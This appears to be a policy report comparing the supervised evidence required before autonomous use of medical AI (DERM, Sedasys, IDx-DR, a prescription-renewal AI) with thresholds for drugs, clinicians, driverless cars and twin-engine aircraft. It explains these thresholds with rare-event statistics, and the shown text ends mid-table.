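In England, general practitioners refer people with suspicious moles or sores to an urgent cancer pathway, and about 6 percent of them turn out to have skin cancer. DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, analyses magnified photographs of these lesions. If it labels a lesion benign, it can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway with advice to watch for changes. A dermatologist reviews the other lesions. In a *second read*, a form of prior review, a clinician also checks the lesions DERM labels benign before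 the patient is discharged.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments and devices for the National Health Service (NHS), changed its position on DERM within a year. Its draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), called for more research before the NHS used the software. The final version, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), allows hospitals to use it, including autonomously, for three years while the company collects more evidence. NICE last reviewed the guidance on 17 March 2026 and kept the recommendations.

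Neither NICE nor NHS England sets a threshold for ending the second read. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises new sites to consider starting with a second read, and says they may move to autonomous use once there is "local confidence" in how they use the software. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) suggests a second read "for an agreed number of interactions", which could be 50 at one hospital and 5,000 at another.

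A second read finds more cancers but removes much of the software's benefit. NICE's outside assessors estimated that a second reader would catch 60 percent of the cancers DERM missed, raising sensitivity from 95 to about 98 percent. At two NHS trusts, second readers overturned 40 to 50 percent of DERM's proposed discharges. Most of those patients did not have cancer, and keeping them on the urgent pathway used time that DERM was supposed to save.

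Two studies suggest that DERM is about as sensitive as dermatologists, but neither tested for equivalence. In the first, DERM's sensitivity was 94.0 percent, compared with 97.0 percent for dermatologists working from photographs, though its true sensitivity could plausibly have been as low as 85 percent. In the second, DERM's sensitivity was 96.0 percent, compared with 93.8 percent for a dermatologist who saw the patient. NICE's committee found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists.

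The company's larger data set covers 85,955 lesions assessed in the NHS from April 2020 to November 2023 and gives a sensitivity of 97 percent for all skin cancers. Only 27,747 of those lesions counted towards this figure, because the rest lacked a recent software version or a usable final outcome. An earlier report on the first two trusts, *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, covered 1,150 confirmed cancers and found that no patient had returned with a discharged lesion that proved cancerous. That result reflects the combined performance of DERM and the second readers, and it includes only patients who came back. In a commentary with the same title, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) point out that the company modified the algorithm partway through, so the results cover two versions.

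An independent hospital study shows more clearly what the second read catches. Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at a department in North West England from November 2024. Dermatologists reviewed 311 lesions for which DERM had suggested a diagnosis, discharging 231 and calling 80 in for an examination. Biopsies then found four cancers among the lesions that DERM had labelled benign.

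The four cancers are 1.3 percent of the 311, and the true share may be higher because most of the discharged lesions were never biopsied. Three of the four were basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread, and the fourth was a squamous cell carcinoma, which is more dangerous. Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing human review may be premature. They also found that DERM flagged 95.3 percent of the cancers in biopsied lesions, while dermatologists named cancer as their first diagnosis in 88.5 percent. But this comparison favours DERM, because most lesions it cleared were never biopsied.

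At the rate in this study, a second read of 250 lesions would have about a 96 percent chance of revealing at least one missed cancer. A few hundred supervised cases can therefore expose DERM's main danger, missed cancers, though they could not do the same for a renewal AI with very rare errors. Nobody expects perfect sensitivity, but the hospitals have no agreed pass mark, so a site that finds three missed cancers has no agreed way to decide whether three is too many.

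NICE requires a clinician to review cases from people with black or brown skin throughout the three years. Skin Analytics' data showed no missed cancers in this group, but the group was small, and in DERM's two comparative studies at most 1 percent of participants had black skin. The company's *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* puts the group at 2 to 4 percent of patients, so the extra review adds little work.

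### Sedasys: a machine with clinicians at the bedside

Sedasys gave patients propofol, a fast-acting sedative, during examinations of the stomach or bowel. Too much propofol can stop a patient's breathing. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* describes how the machine monitored blood pressure, oxygen, exhaled carbon dioxide, heart rhythm and the patient's response to sounds, and used these readings to control the depth of sedation. Of the four devices, it came closest to prescribing, because its decisions changed how much of a drug the patient received.

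Johnson & Johnson tested its Sedasys sedation machine in a randomised trial of about 1,000 patients, roughly half of whom were sedated by the machine. The main outcome was how far and how long patients' oxygen levels fell. Such falls are common enough to compare between groups in a trial of that size, but deaths from sedation are much rarer. Even with no deaths among the 500 or so patients sedated by Sedasys, the upper bound on the death rate would have been 0.6 percent, far too high to be reassuring for a routine examination.

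The FDA approved the sedation machine in 2013 for relatively healthy adults and required that an anaesthesia professional be immediately available. This safeguard suits sedation because the effects of a wrong dose appear within minutes, while someone can still help. A physician standing by during a lisinopril renewal would not see a rise in potassium, which may take weeks to develop.

Johnson & Johnson stopped selling Sedasys in 2016 after poor sales. The requirement to keep an anaesthesia professional nearby probably reduced the savings the machine could offer. It was not in use long enough for anyone to learn how often it caused the rarest injuries.

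### What an accuracy trial and a supervised count can detect

The IDx-DR trial measured sensitivity and specificity separately, while a supervised phase usually produces a single agreement rate. The difference matters most when few patients have the condition the AI must detect.

If the 2.2 percent of lisinopril patients with high potassium were the only ones whose renewal a physician should stop, an AI that approved every request without asking any questions would be right 97.8 percent of the time. It would have a 35 percent chance of passing a test like Legion's, with at most 4 disagreements allowed in 250 cases, even if reviewers recognised every error, whereas an accuracy trial would show that its sensitivity was zero.

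A group of 250 lisinopril patients would include only five or six with high potassium. To test sensitivity with the same targets as IDx-DR, investigators would need 149 patients with high potassium, so they would have to test the blood of about 6,800 ordinary lisinopril patients. They could test fewer by recruiting people with kidney disease, much as the IDx-DR investigators looked for patients with poorly controlled diabetes. The blood test would also serve as an independent reference standard.

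An accuracy trial can miss problems that appear in ordinary use. The IDx-DR trial excluded people who already had blurred vision or certain other eye conditions. It also kept the AI's results from clinic staff, so it could not show how many patients with a positive result would see a specialist. In the DERM study by Earnshaw and colleagues, 208 lesions went to a dermatologist because the original image was unsuitable for the AI, which affects how much work the software saves. A supervised live phase can measure all of these within a few hundred cases.

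Neither method gives much information about rare and severe errors at these sample sizes. IDx-DR detected all 16 people with the most advanced form of retinopathy, but the upper bound on its miss rate for that group is still 17 percent. It missed one of the 38 people whose disease threatened their sight, so the upper bound for that group is 12 percent. To show that it misses fewer than 1 percent of people with sight-threatening disease, the investigators would have needed 299 such people with no misses. At the frequency in the trial, that would have meant analysing about 6,400 participants instead of 819.

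The trial also wasn't designed to detect other diseases. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the AI did not flag six of them. These are not errors in the FDA-authorised task, but a patient may take an all-clear for diabetic retinopathy to mean that the whole eye is healthy. The label warns against this. Patients may similarly take a renewal as proof that a doctor has checked their health.

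Researchers can use a large silent trial to study rare errors without exposing patients to them. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran another company's X-ray software at five NHS hospital sites for a year while radiologists reported every image as usual. Among 63,083 X-rays, experts confirmed 31 clinically significant misses, most of them subtle or overlapping lesions. The researchers report a miss rate of 0.05 percent of all X-rays, but among the 12,422 that the AI called normal, the rate was 0.25 percent, or 1 in 400. A hospital that supervised only the first 250 normal reports would have had a 46 percent chance of seeing at least one miss.

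A renewal AI could run the same way alongside a clinic's ordinary refill requests. Patients would answer the AI's questions, physicians would decide without seeing its recommendations, and investigators would later compare both the AI's recommendations and the physicians' decisions with the laboratory results.

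## How drugs and human clinicians are released from supervision

Regulators and hospitals had to decide how much evidence to require of new drugs and new clinicians long before medical AI existed. Drug regulators tied the number of patients they require to particular rates of harm. The amount of supervised practice required of clinicians varies widely between hospitals and states, and is based mostly on custom.

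### The 1,500 patients behind a long-term drug

In the 1990s, regulators from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on how many people should take a new long-term drug before it goes on sale. Their guideline, ICH E1, appears in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995). It covers drugs that people take for more than six months for conditions that don't threaten life, including many on Doctronic's list. The guideline is still in force, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E1 Population exposure*.

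| People taking the drug | For how long | Harms the numbers should reveal | Upper bound if a harm never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 in total | Any length of time | Those affecting about 1 percent of patients within three months | 0.2% |
| 300 to 600 | Six months | Delayed harms affecting 0.5 to 5 percent | 0.5% to 1% |
| 100 | One year | Serious harms affecting more than 3 percent a year | 3% |

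The regulators themselves used the rule of three, reasoning that if 100 people take a drug for a year without a serious reaction, the yearly rate is probably no higher than 3 percent. They also acknowledged that trials with 1,500 patients are not expected to characterise harms affecting fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. At that rate, there is a 78 percent chance of at least one case among the 1,500, but a single case is seldom enough to estimate a rate or to show that the drug caused it. At 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one case is 14 percent.

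These numbers are partly a compromise. The regulators considered when side effects had appeared in the past, the probability of detecting them and what was practical, and they called the choice of 100 people for a year largely a judgement. Japan accepted as few as 500 patients in total because it required companies to keep monitoring for harm after the drug went on sale. Still, the guideline shows which rate of harm each number is meant to detect, while Utah has published nothing comparable for its threshold of 250.

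Doctronic's original 250 and 1,000 patients add up to 1,250, not far from the drug total. But everyone in a drug programme takes the same drug, and some must take it for a year. Doctronic's patients take any of about 190 drugs, and the contract sets no follow-up period. Drug companies must also collect their evidence before selling the drug, whereas 1,000 of Doctronic's 1,250 patients come after autonomous operation begins.

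The guideline calls for more patients in several situations, including when a drug's benefit is small or uncertain and when a drug may add to an illness that is already common. Both could apply to an AI that renews lisinopril, because nobody has measured the AI's benefit over ordinary renewal and some patients on lisinopril develop high potassium anyway. If so, 1,500 would be too few by the regulators' reasoning.

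### Troglitazone and liver failure

Troglitazone, a diabetes drug, was tested in well over the guideline's total number of people but still caused fatal liver failure after it went on sale. NIH's *LiverTox* (2018), a reference work on liver injury from drugs, records that 2,510 people took it in American trials. A liver enzyme that leaks from damaged cells rose to more than three times the normal limit in 1.9 percent of them, compared with 0.6 percent on placebo, and two patients developed jaundice. American sales began in 1997, reports of the deaths began within a year, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in March 2000.

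The FDA received 94 reports of liver failure in patients taking troglitazone. In *Troglitazone-induced liver failure*, Graham, Green and colleagues (2003) found that only 11 of the patients with acute failure recovered without a transplant. Allowing for unreported cases, they estimated one liver failure for every 600 to 1,500 patients who took the drug for 26 months. Faich and Moseley, as summarised by NIH, arrived at a much lower estimate of about 1 in 20,000 a year, based on 83 severe cases in 1.6 million person-years of use. Much of the difference may come from unreported cases, which a count of reports leaves out.

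If each of the 2,510 trial patients had taken troglitazone for six months at a constant risk, the trials would have had the following chances of including a liver failure:

| Estimate | Liver failures per person-year | Chance of at least one in the trials |
|---|---|---|
| Graham and colleagues, highest | 1 in 1,300 | 62% |
| Graham and colleagues, lowest | 1 in 3,250 | 32% |
| Faich and Moseley | 1 in 20,000 | 6% |

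Even at the highest rate, trials ten times the size of Doctronic's first phase would have missed the danger more than a third of the time.

Most drugs withdrawn for liver damage have caused death or a transplant in at most 1 patient in 10,000, according to the FDA's *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009). The agency therefore looks for a milder, more common injury. Under a rule of thumb called *Hy's Law*, the warning sign is a sharp rise in both liver enzymes and bilirubin (the pigment that causes jaundice), with no blocked bile duct or other explanation. Roughly one in ten patients with this sign, at least, will die or need a transplant. One case in a trial is worrying, and two are strong evidence that the drug can cause liver failure. Trials of dilevalol, a blood pressure drug, produced two cases among about 1,000 people. The FDA did not approve it, and a study in Portugal later found fatal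 liver injury.

If both of troglitazone's jaundice cases met the full definition, the rule implied at least one liver failure per 12,550 patients. The trials therefore contained a warning of liver failure, even though they were too small to measure its rate directly.

A renewal pilot could look for milder events in the same way. Deaths from high potassium would almost certainly be too rare to appear in 250 cases, but renewals of lisinopril without a recent blood test would be common enough to appear. But nobody knows how many missing tests correspond to one serious injury. Physicians learned the ratio for liver damage by following jaundiced patients to see who died, and a renewal pilot would need similar follow-up.

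Troglitazone also shows how safeguards can fail after release. The FDA recommended regular liver tests, but fewer than 5 percent of patients in one health database had all of them. Graham and colleagues concluded that most patients probably went from a healthy liver to irreversible damage within a month, so even monthly tests could have come too late. Faich and Moseley disagreed and took the falling number of reports as a sign that testing worked. The drug was available for only three months in Britain, compared with about three years in the United States.

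Acute liver failure without a known cause affects fewer than one person in a million a year, so a few dozen reports in people taking troglitazone stood out and gave physicians a reason to suspect the drug. High potassium in someone taking lisinopril would not stand out, so a faulty prescription-renewal AI could injure more people before anyone noticed a pattern.

### Hospital checks on newly authorised clinicians

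A licensed physician in the United States also needs each hospital's permission, called *privileges*, to perform particular treatments there. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, requires a *focused professional practice evaluation* for every new privilege. Its *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)* allows no exemption for board certification, experience or reputation.

The evaluation begins when the hospital grants the privilege. Colleagues may watch the clinician work, review patient charts retrospectively or compare infection rates.

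The Joint Commission lets each hospital set the criteria and duration of the evaluation but requires it to do so in advance. Vanderbilt University Medical Center uses the first six months or a preset number of procedures. For a group of similar privileges, the Joint Commission's *Standards BoosterPak for Focused Professional Practice Evaluation/Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE/OPPE)* (2013) gives the example of reviewing any ten cases from the group. If none of the ten involves harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 26 percent. A review this small can identify a clinician who clearly lacks the necessary skills, but hospitals must rely on earlier training to have prevented rarer errors.

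Two of the Joint Commission's rules would also suit AI pilots. First, hospitals can't judge a whole group of privileges by reviewing only one of them. Under the same rule, an AI's record on aspirin renewals wouldn't be enough to release it from supervision for the other blood thinners. Second, when a clinician has few local patients, hospitals may add records from another hospital, but those records can't replace local evidence. A second state could sensibly treat Doctronic's Utah results the same way, as a supplement to its own evidence.

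Hospitals often neglect the evaluation. *Joint Commission Update 2026* (Vargas, 2026) lists it twice among the ten medical staff requirements that inspectors most often found hospitals breaking in 2025. Some files contained no evidence that anyone had evaluated the clinician, and others held a generic form that did not cover the clinician's specific privileges. The Joint Commission kept the requirement when it rewrote its standards for 2026.

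### Three supervised operations and a much longer learning curve

Surgeons who start using a robot usually perform their first operations with a *proctor*, an experienced surgeon who watches and can advise. At Deaconess Hospital, a surgeon new to the robot completes a tutorial, simulator exercises and four hours of hands-on practice, assists in two operations, and then performs three under a proctor. Across the policies of 42 US hospitals, the average number of proctored operations was also about three, with a range of 1 to 10.

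Professional standards are more specific about the proctor's experience than about the number of supervised cases. The American Urological Association's *Robotic Surgery (Urologic) SOP* calls for proctors who have performed at least 50 robotic operations, including 20 similar to the one they are observing, and for written confirmation that the surgeon is competent. Urology Times reports that a hospital committee may then choose how many cases the surgeon needs before receiving unrestricted privileges. Doctronic's contract sets no minimum experience for its reviewers.

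Studies of *learning curves*, which track a surgeon's results from the first case on, suggest that three operations are far too few for results to settle. *From practice to perfection* (Krantz Andersson, Oksanen and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,281 robotic hysterectomies by six surgeons in Stockholm. *Learning curves in robotic and laparoscopic colorectal surgery* (Nocera, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2026) combined 114 studies of bowel operations. *Learning Curves in Robotic Urological Oncological Surgery* (Tokas, Mavridis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 82 studies of cancer surgery.

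| Operation | Operating time levels off after | Results for patients |
|---|---|---|
| Robotic hysterectomy | 50 cases | Complications start to fall after 150 |
| Colon surgery, keyhole or robotic | 38 cases | Major complications level off after 18, then fall again after 67 |
| Rectal surgery, keyhole or robotic | 56 cases | Major complications level off after 82 |
| Robotic prostate removal | 200 to 400 cases | Urinary continence levels off after 200 to 300 |

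These case counts rest on weak evidence. About 80 percent of the analyses that Nocera and colleagues examined measured operating time, fewer than a quarter measured complications, and a third divided the learning phases arbitrarily. *Systematic review of learning curves in robot‐assisted surgery* (Soomro, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) found 49 studies based on patient data, all observational. The Stockholm figure of 150 is especially uncertain because the researchers picked the turning point by looking at a graph, and the trend was not statistically distinguishable from flat either before or after it.

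Operating time is easy to measure and levels off early, but surgeons can become fast before they can operate safely. An AI's agreement rate has the same weakness.

Krantz Andersson and colleagues suggest that experienced surgeons accompany beginners until the 150th case, but concede that this would be very hard to arrange. At the average pace of the six surgeons, reaching 150 cases would take more than five years. Hospitals choose a number that their senior surgeons have time to supervise, which probably explains much of the gap between three proctored cases and the length of the learning curves.

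The injuries that matter most are also too rare to appear in three operations. *The Learning-Curve for Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Meyers, 1995) covers 55 surgeons who removed 8,839 gallbladders by keyhole surgery. They injured the bile duct 15 times, and about 90 percent of those injuries occurred within a surgeon's first 30 cases. The risk, estimated with a statistical model, was 1.7 percent in a surgeon's first operation and 0.17 percent in the fiftieth. Even at the first-operation risk, a surgeon would have a 95 percent chance of completing three operations without injuring the bile duct.

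A proctor therefore has to judge how the surgeon operates, including whether they identify the bile duct before cutting. *Expert Consensus Recommendations for Robotic Surgery Credentialing* (Stefanidis, Huffman and colleagues, 2022) recommends that hospitals grant privileges based on video review and clearly defined benchmarks. Doctronic's reviewers similarly already judge the AI's questions as well as its decisions.

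### Supervised hours for nurse practitioners

Nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced degrees, diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, so their supervision is a closer comparison for Doctronic than a surgeon's is. According to Becker's *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* (2026), 27 states and Washington, D.C. give them full authority to practise without a physician's oversight, though some of these states first require a period of supervised work.

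In 2019, the California Health Care Foundation (2019) found that 15 jurisdictions required no physician oversight after licensing, 22 required it permanently, and 14 ended it after a set number of hours. The thresholds vary enormously:

| State | Supervised or prior practice |
|---|---|
| Colorado (2021) | 750 hours |
| Connecticut (2021) | 3 years and at least 2,000 hours |
| New York | 3,600 hours |
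| Oklahoma | 6,240 hours |

The first two figures come from the California Health Care Foundation (2021) and the others from Qualiphy, a telehealth company. New York's rule has been temporary. CM&F Group's *NP Full Practice Authority in 2026* (2026) warned that it would expire on 1 July 2026 unless the legislature acted, and that experienced nurse practitioners would then again need formal agreements with physicians.

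Oklahoma requires nurse practitioners to complete 6,240 hours of supervised practice, about eight times as many as Colorado, though they are unlikely to need that much more practice. The Oklahoma figure equals exactly three years of 40-hour weeks, so it looks more like a chosen length of time than a number calculated from patient harm. None of the thresholds is tied to a stated rate of harm that it is meant to rule out.

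Hours are also a different unit from supervised cases. At 20 minutes per patient, 750 hours would cover 2,250 patients and 6,240 hours would cover 18,720. But supervision in these states usually means an agreement with a physician who is available for advice and may review some charts. The physician doesn't approve each prescription, so a clean record over thousands of patients is much weaker evidence than a clean record over the same number of cases that a physician checked individually.

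### How an AI differs from a new clinician

Proposals to license medical AI often compare it with a newly qualified clinician. The differences point in both directions:

| Difference | Effect on the AI's threshold | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has not gone through years of examined clinical training | Higher | Independent tests of the same task can fill part of the gap |
| One fault can affect every patient | Higher | The effect depends on how many people use the AI |
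| The AI has no licence to lose | Somewhat higher | The company can accept liability |
| A fixed version needs no cases for practice | Lower | It also doesn't improve with practice |
| Developers can log and replay its decisions | Lower | Replay can't reveal facts that nobody collected |
| Developers can correct it everywhere at once | Lower | Someone must first notice the fault |

A new family doctor in the United States has spent at least seven years in medical school and residency, where they took examinations and supervisors checked their work. Ten reviewed charts add to that record. Doctronic's main published evidence before its pilot was a study of 500 urgent-care encounters, so its supervised cases have to provide a much larger share of the total evidence.

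The strongest argument for a higher threshold for AI is that one system can treat far more patients than one clinician. Suppose one in ten new clinicians and one in ten new AI systems have a blind spot that injures 1 percent of their patients. If 1,000 clinicians handle 2 million renewals a year between them, about 100 have the blind spot, and they injure about 2,000 patients. If a single AI handles all 2 million, there is a 90 percent chance that the blind spot injures nobody and a 10 percent chance that it injures 20,000. The average is 2,000 injuries in both cases, but the worst case with the AI is ten times that number.

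Testing the AI also takes far fewer supervised cases. Reviewing 250 decisions by each of 1,000 clinicians would take 250,000 cases. For the AI, 250 cases in total would give the same 92 percent chance of exposing the blind spot, assuming that reviewers miss nothing. Even 3,000 cases would be 0.15 percent of one year's renewals. Hospitals have a good reason to stop at three proctored operations, since every new surgeon needs a separate set, but that reason doesn't apply to the developer of a widely used AI.

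Clinicians can share faults too. Even if a surgeon's learning period lasts 200 operations, at least a third of bile duct injuries in American keyhole surgery happened after it, and some may reflect errors in a widely taught technique. Correcting such an error means retraining thousands of surgeons, whereas an AI developer could take just a day to add a missing question about salt substitutes to every renewal interview.

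Being able to correct an AI quickly is a fair reason for a lower threshold, provided that someone also finds the fault quickly. An AI that issues 2 million renewals a year, with a harmful decision in 1 of every 1,000, would make about 1,000 harmful decisions if the fault went unnoticed for six months. Correcting it within a day of discovery would not help those patients. Japan's lower requirement for drug trials depended on surveillance after release, and an AI should have to meet the same condition before its threshold is lowered.

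Another difference is that surgeons improve with practice, while a fixed version of an AI is no better at case 250 than at case 1. Part of a surgeon's supervised phase is for teaching, and good teaching shortens it. In a study by van der Sluis and colleagues, listed in *The learning curve of robotic esophagectomy*, a surgeon needed 70 robotic operations on the esophagus to become proficient, while a trainee under that surgeon's supervision needed 24.

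Liability is a weaker argument for adding supervised cases. A clinician who renews prescriptions carelessly risks being sued and losing their career. The AI faces neither risk, and 1,000 more supervised cases wouldn't change that. A contract that makes the company pay for injuries would give the company a reason to look for faults in the AI.

Regulators could also limit an AI's caseload, like that of a new clinician. If a state capped an AI at 2,000 renewals in its first year of autonomous operation, and 1 in 1,000 of its decisions were harmful, it would make about two harmful decisions instead of the 2,000 expected at national scale. The state could raise the cap as outcome data came in.

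## Evidence required of driverless cars, aircraft and critical software

A cap on an AI's caseload lets regulators gather evidence before many people depend on the system. Transport regulators have taken a similar approach for decades. They first gave driverless cars and twin-engine airliners limited permission to operate, then widened it as results came in, because the accidents they most wanted to prevent are too rare to measure in advance.

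### How many miles prove a driverless car safe

In 2016, two researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove their safety by road testing alone. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, took as their standard the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013. If the test cars have no fatal crashes, the distance follows from the same formula that gives the rule of three:

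n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09/100,000,000) = about 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour would have to drive day and night for 12.5 years just to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the cars were no worse than human drivers.

Showing that they are better takes much longer, because deaths will occur and the developer has to distinguish two similar rates. Suppose the cars' true death rate is 20 percent below the human rate. Kalra and Paddock use this formula:

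n = λ1 × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ0 − λ1))²

Here λ0 is the human death rate per mile and λ1 is the cars' rate. The value 1.645 corresponds to 95 percent confidence and 0.842 to 80 percent power. The formula gives about 11 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 124 deaths and the driverless cars about 99. Chance typically moves such a count by about 10, so a gap of 25 is just wide enough to detect reliably. In a tenth of the distance, the gap would be two or three deaths, which chance could easily produce.

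| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than the human one, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 percent better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

For an improvement of only 5 percent, the distance for deaths rises to 215 billion miles.

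The formula relies on a bell-curve approximation, which *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises as inaccurate when crashes are few. The error matters most for very safe cars. If the cars' death rate were 80 percent below the human rate, the formula would require 177 million miles of driving, which is too few, because even a record without deaths requires 275 million. An exact calculation requires about 580 million miles with at most two deaths.

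Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone and would also need simulations, pilot studies and rules designed to change as evidence arrived. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016), the safety engineer Peter Bishop proposed counting crashes instead of deaths, which would take only about a million miles. He reasoned that seat belts and airbags would still keep most crashes from becoming fatal when a computer is driving. His method works if driverless cars have the same mix of mild and severe crashes as human drivers, which nobody could check in 2016.

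### California's steps and the Cruise suspension

California asks for far fewer miles than any of these calculations. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gives permission in steps, which the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes as revised in 2026. For ordinary cars, the steps are:

1. testing with a safety driver who can take over, for at least 50,000 miles;
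2. testing without a driver, for at least another 50,000 miles;
3. commercial deployment.

Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each testing step. The company must also prepare a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use.

The required 50,000 miles are weak evidence of safety on their own. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, cites a national rate of 3.3 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average human driver has an 85 percent chance of driving 50,000 miles without such a crash, and a car that crashes five times as often still has a 44 percent chance. The required miles can reveal problems such as braking for shadows or blocking intersections, but most of the evidence about injuries has to come from the safety case.

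The rules are stricter about changes. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, any of seven specified changes requires a modified permit, and a modification brings further mileage requirements. The changes range from a different level of automation to different days of operation. Doctronic's contract has no comparable rule.

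Few companies complete all the steps. The California State Assembly counted 36 companies with permits to test with a driver. Six had received a permit for driverless testing, and three had received one for driverless deployment.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was one of the companies with California permits for driverless testing and deployment. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended those permits that month, saying that the vehicles were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers.

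The DMV could justify this decision without a crash rate because the car had failed to recognise that a person was underneath it, and every other Cruise car ran similar software. The dispute about what Cruise had disclosed also made its other safety data harder to trust. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) count the crash as one of two that were enough to damage public confidence and shut down driverless programs.

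### What Waymo's 271 million miles can show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance that RAND calculated would be required if no deaths occurred. RAND estimated that 100 cars would take 12.5 years to drive that far, whereas Waymo now has thousands of cars. But Waymo collected nearly all of this evidence after opening its service to the public. In 2020, the first year of that service, its cars drove only about 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix. Kalra and Paddock were therefore right that road testing could not provide this evidence before release.

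Waymo compares its crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. The comparison leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and counts crashes regardless of fault. People fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure for injuries to account for them. It doesn't do this for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

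The published differences and percentages imply these counts:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% fewer |
| Death alone | Not reported separately | — | Too few miles to test |

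Three serious crashes are enough for a firm conclusion because human drivers would have had many more. Even allowing for chance, the true rate is probably at least 87 percent below the human one, if the comparison is fair. Larger improvements take fewer miles to demonstrate. Showing a 20 percent reduction in injuries takes 161 million miles by RAND's figures, but showing an 80 percent reduction would take only about 8 million.

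Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's death rate is lower than that of human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in the 271 million miles Waymo has driven. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo, none of which appeared to be its fault. Two of them, in San Francisco and Arizona, happened before the end of June. Two deaths would put the upper bound on Waymo's rate at 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate. This comparison is unfavorable to Waymo because it counts in full a death in a crash with five or more vehicles, like the one in San Francisco. But a lower count would not settle the matter either, because even if Waymo's death rate were 80 percent below the human one, it would need roughly twice its present mileage to have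 a good chance of showing it.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found a large improvement, using a different method. Teoh and colleagues read the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and judged which crashes would have led a reasonable person to call the police. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same areas. The rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

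The researchers could not do the same for Cruise or other companies because only Waymo published its driverless mileage. Crash counts can mislead without mileage. In Los Angeles County, Waymo's crashes rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025 as the company added cars, but the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that its crash rate per mile was falling.

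Waymo's figures also provide a check on Bishop's suggestion. About one in 61 of its injury crashes led to a serious injury or death, compared with about one in 18 for human drivers. Waymo's ratio rests on only three such crashes, but it suggests that the mix of mild and severe crashes changed. The change was favourable, so counting all injury crashes would have understated the improvement. A different system could have fewer minor crashes than human drivers but more deadly ones.

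The figures pool many versions of Waymo's software and cover only surface streets, so they don't measure safety on freeways. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Nobody was hurt, but on 11 November the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" there. It let them continue on other streets.

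Waymo had already tried to correct the problem before the California DMV banned its robotaxis from freeways. Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, reports 13 construction-zone incidents in April and May, after which Waymo took its cars off freeways and recalled the software. To lift the ban, the DMV requires Waymo to demonstrate "effective corrective actions", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV acted on repeated freeway failures that could have killed road workers, without waiting for a death and despite Waymo's excellent record on city streets.

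### How twin-engine aircraft earned longer routes

For decades, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, because an aircraft that loses one of two engines depends entirely on the other. As much more reliable engines came into service in the 1980s, the FAA allowed routes up to 120 minutes from an airport in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. The rules for these longer routes are called *ETOPS*, or extended operations.

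How far an aircraft could go depended on experience, measured in *engine-hours*, and on the rate at which engines shut down in flight. An eight-hour flight with two engines adds 16 engine-hours. The experience requirements in the table come from older guidance quoted in the FAA's *Airworthiness standards*, a document about the Boeing 777. The shutdown rates come from the FAA's *Appendix K* and from rules the FAA (2007) issued later.

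| Maximum time from an airport | Usual experience | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|---|
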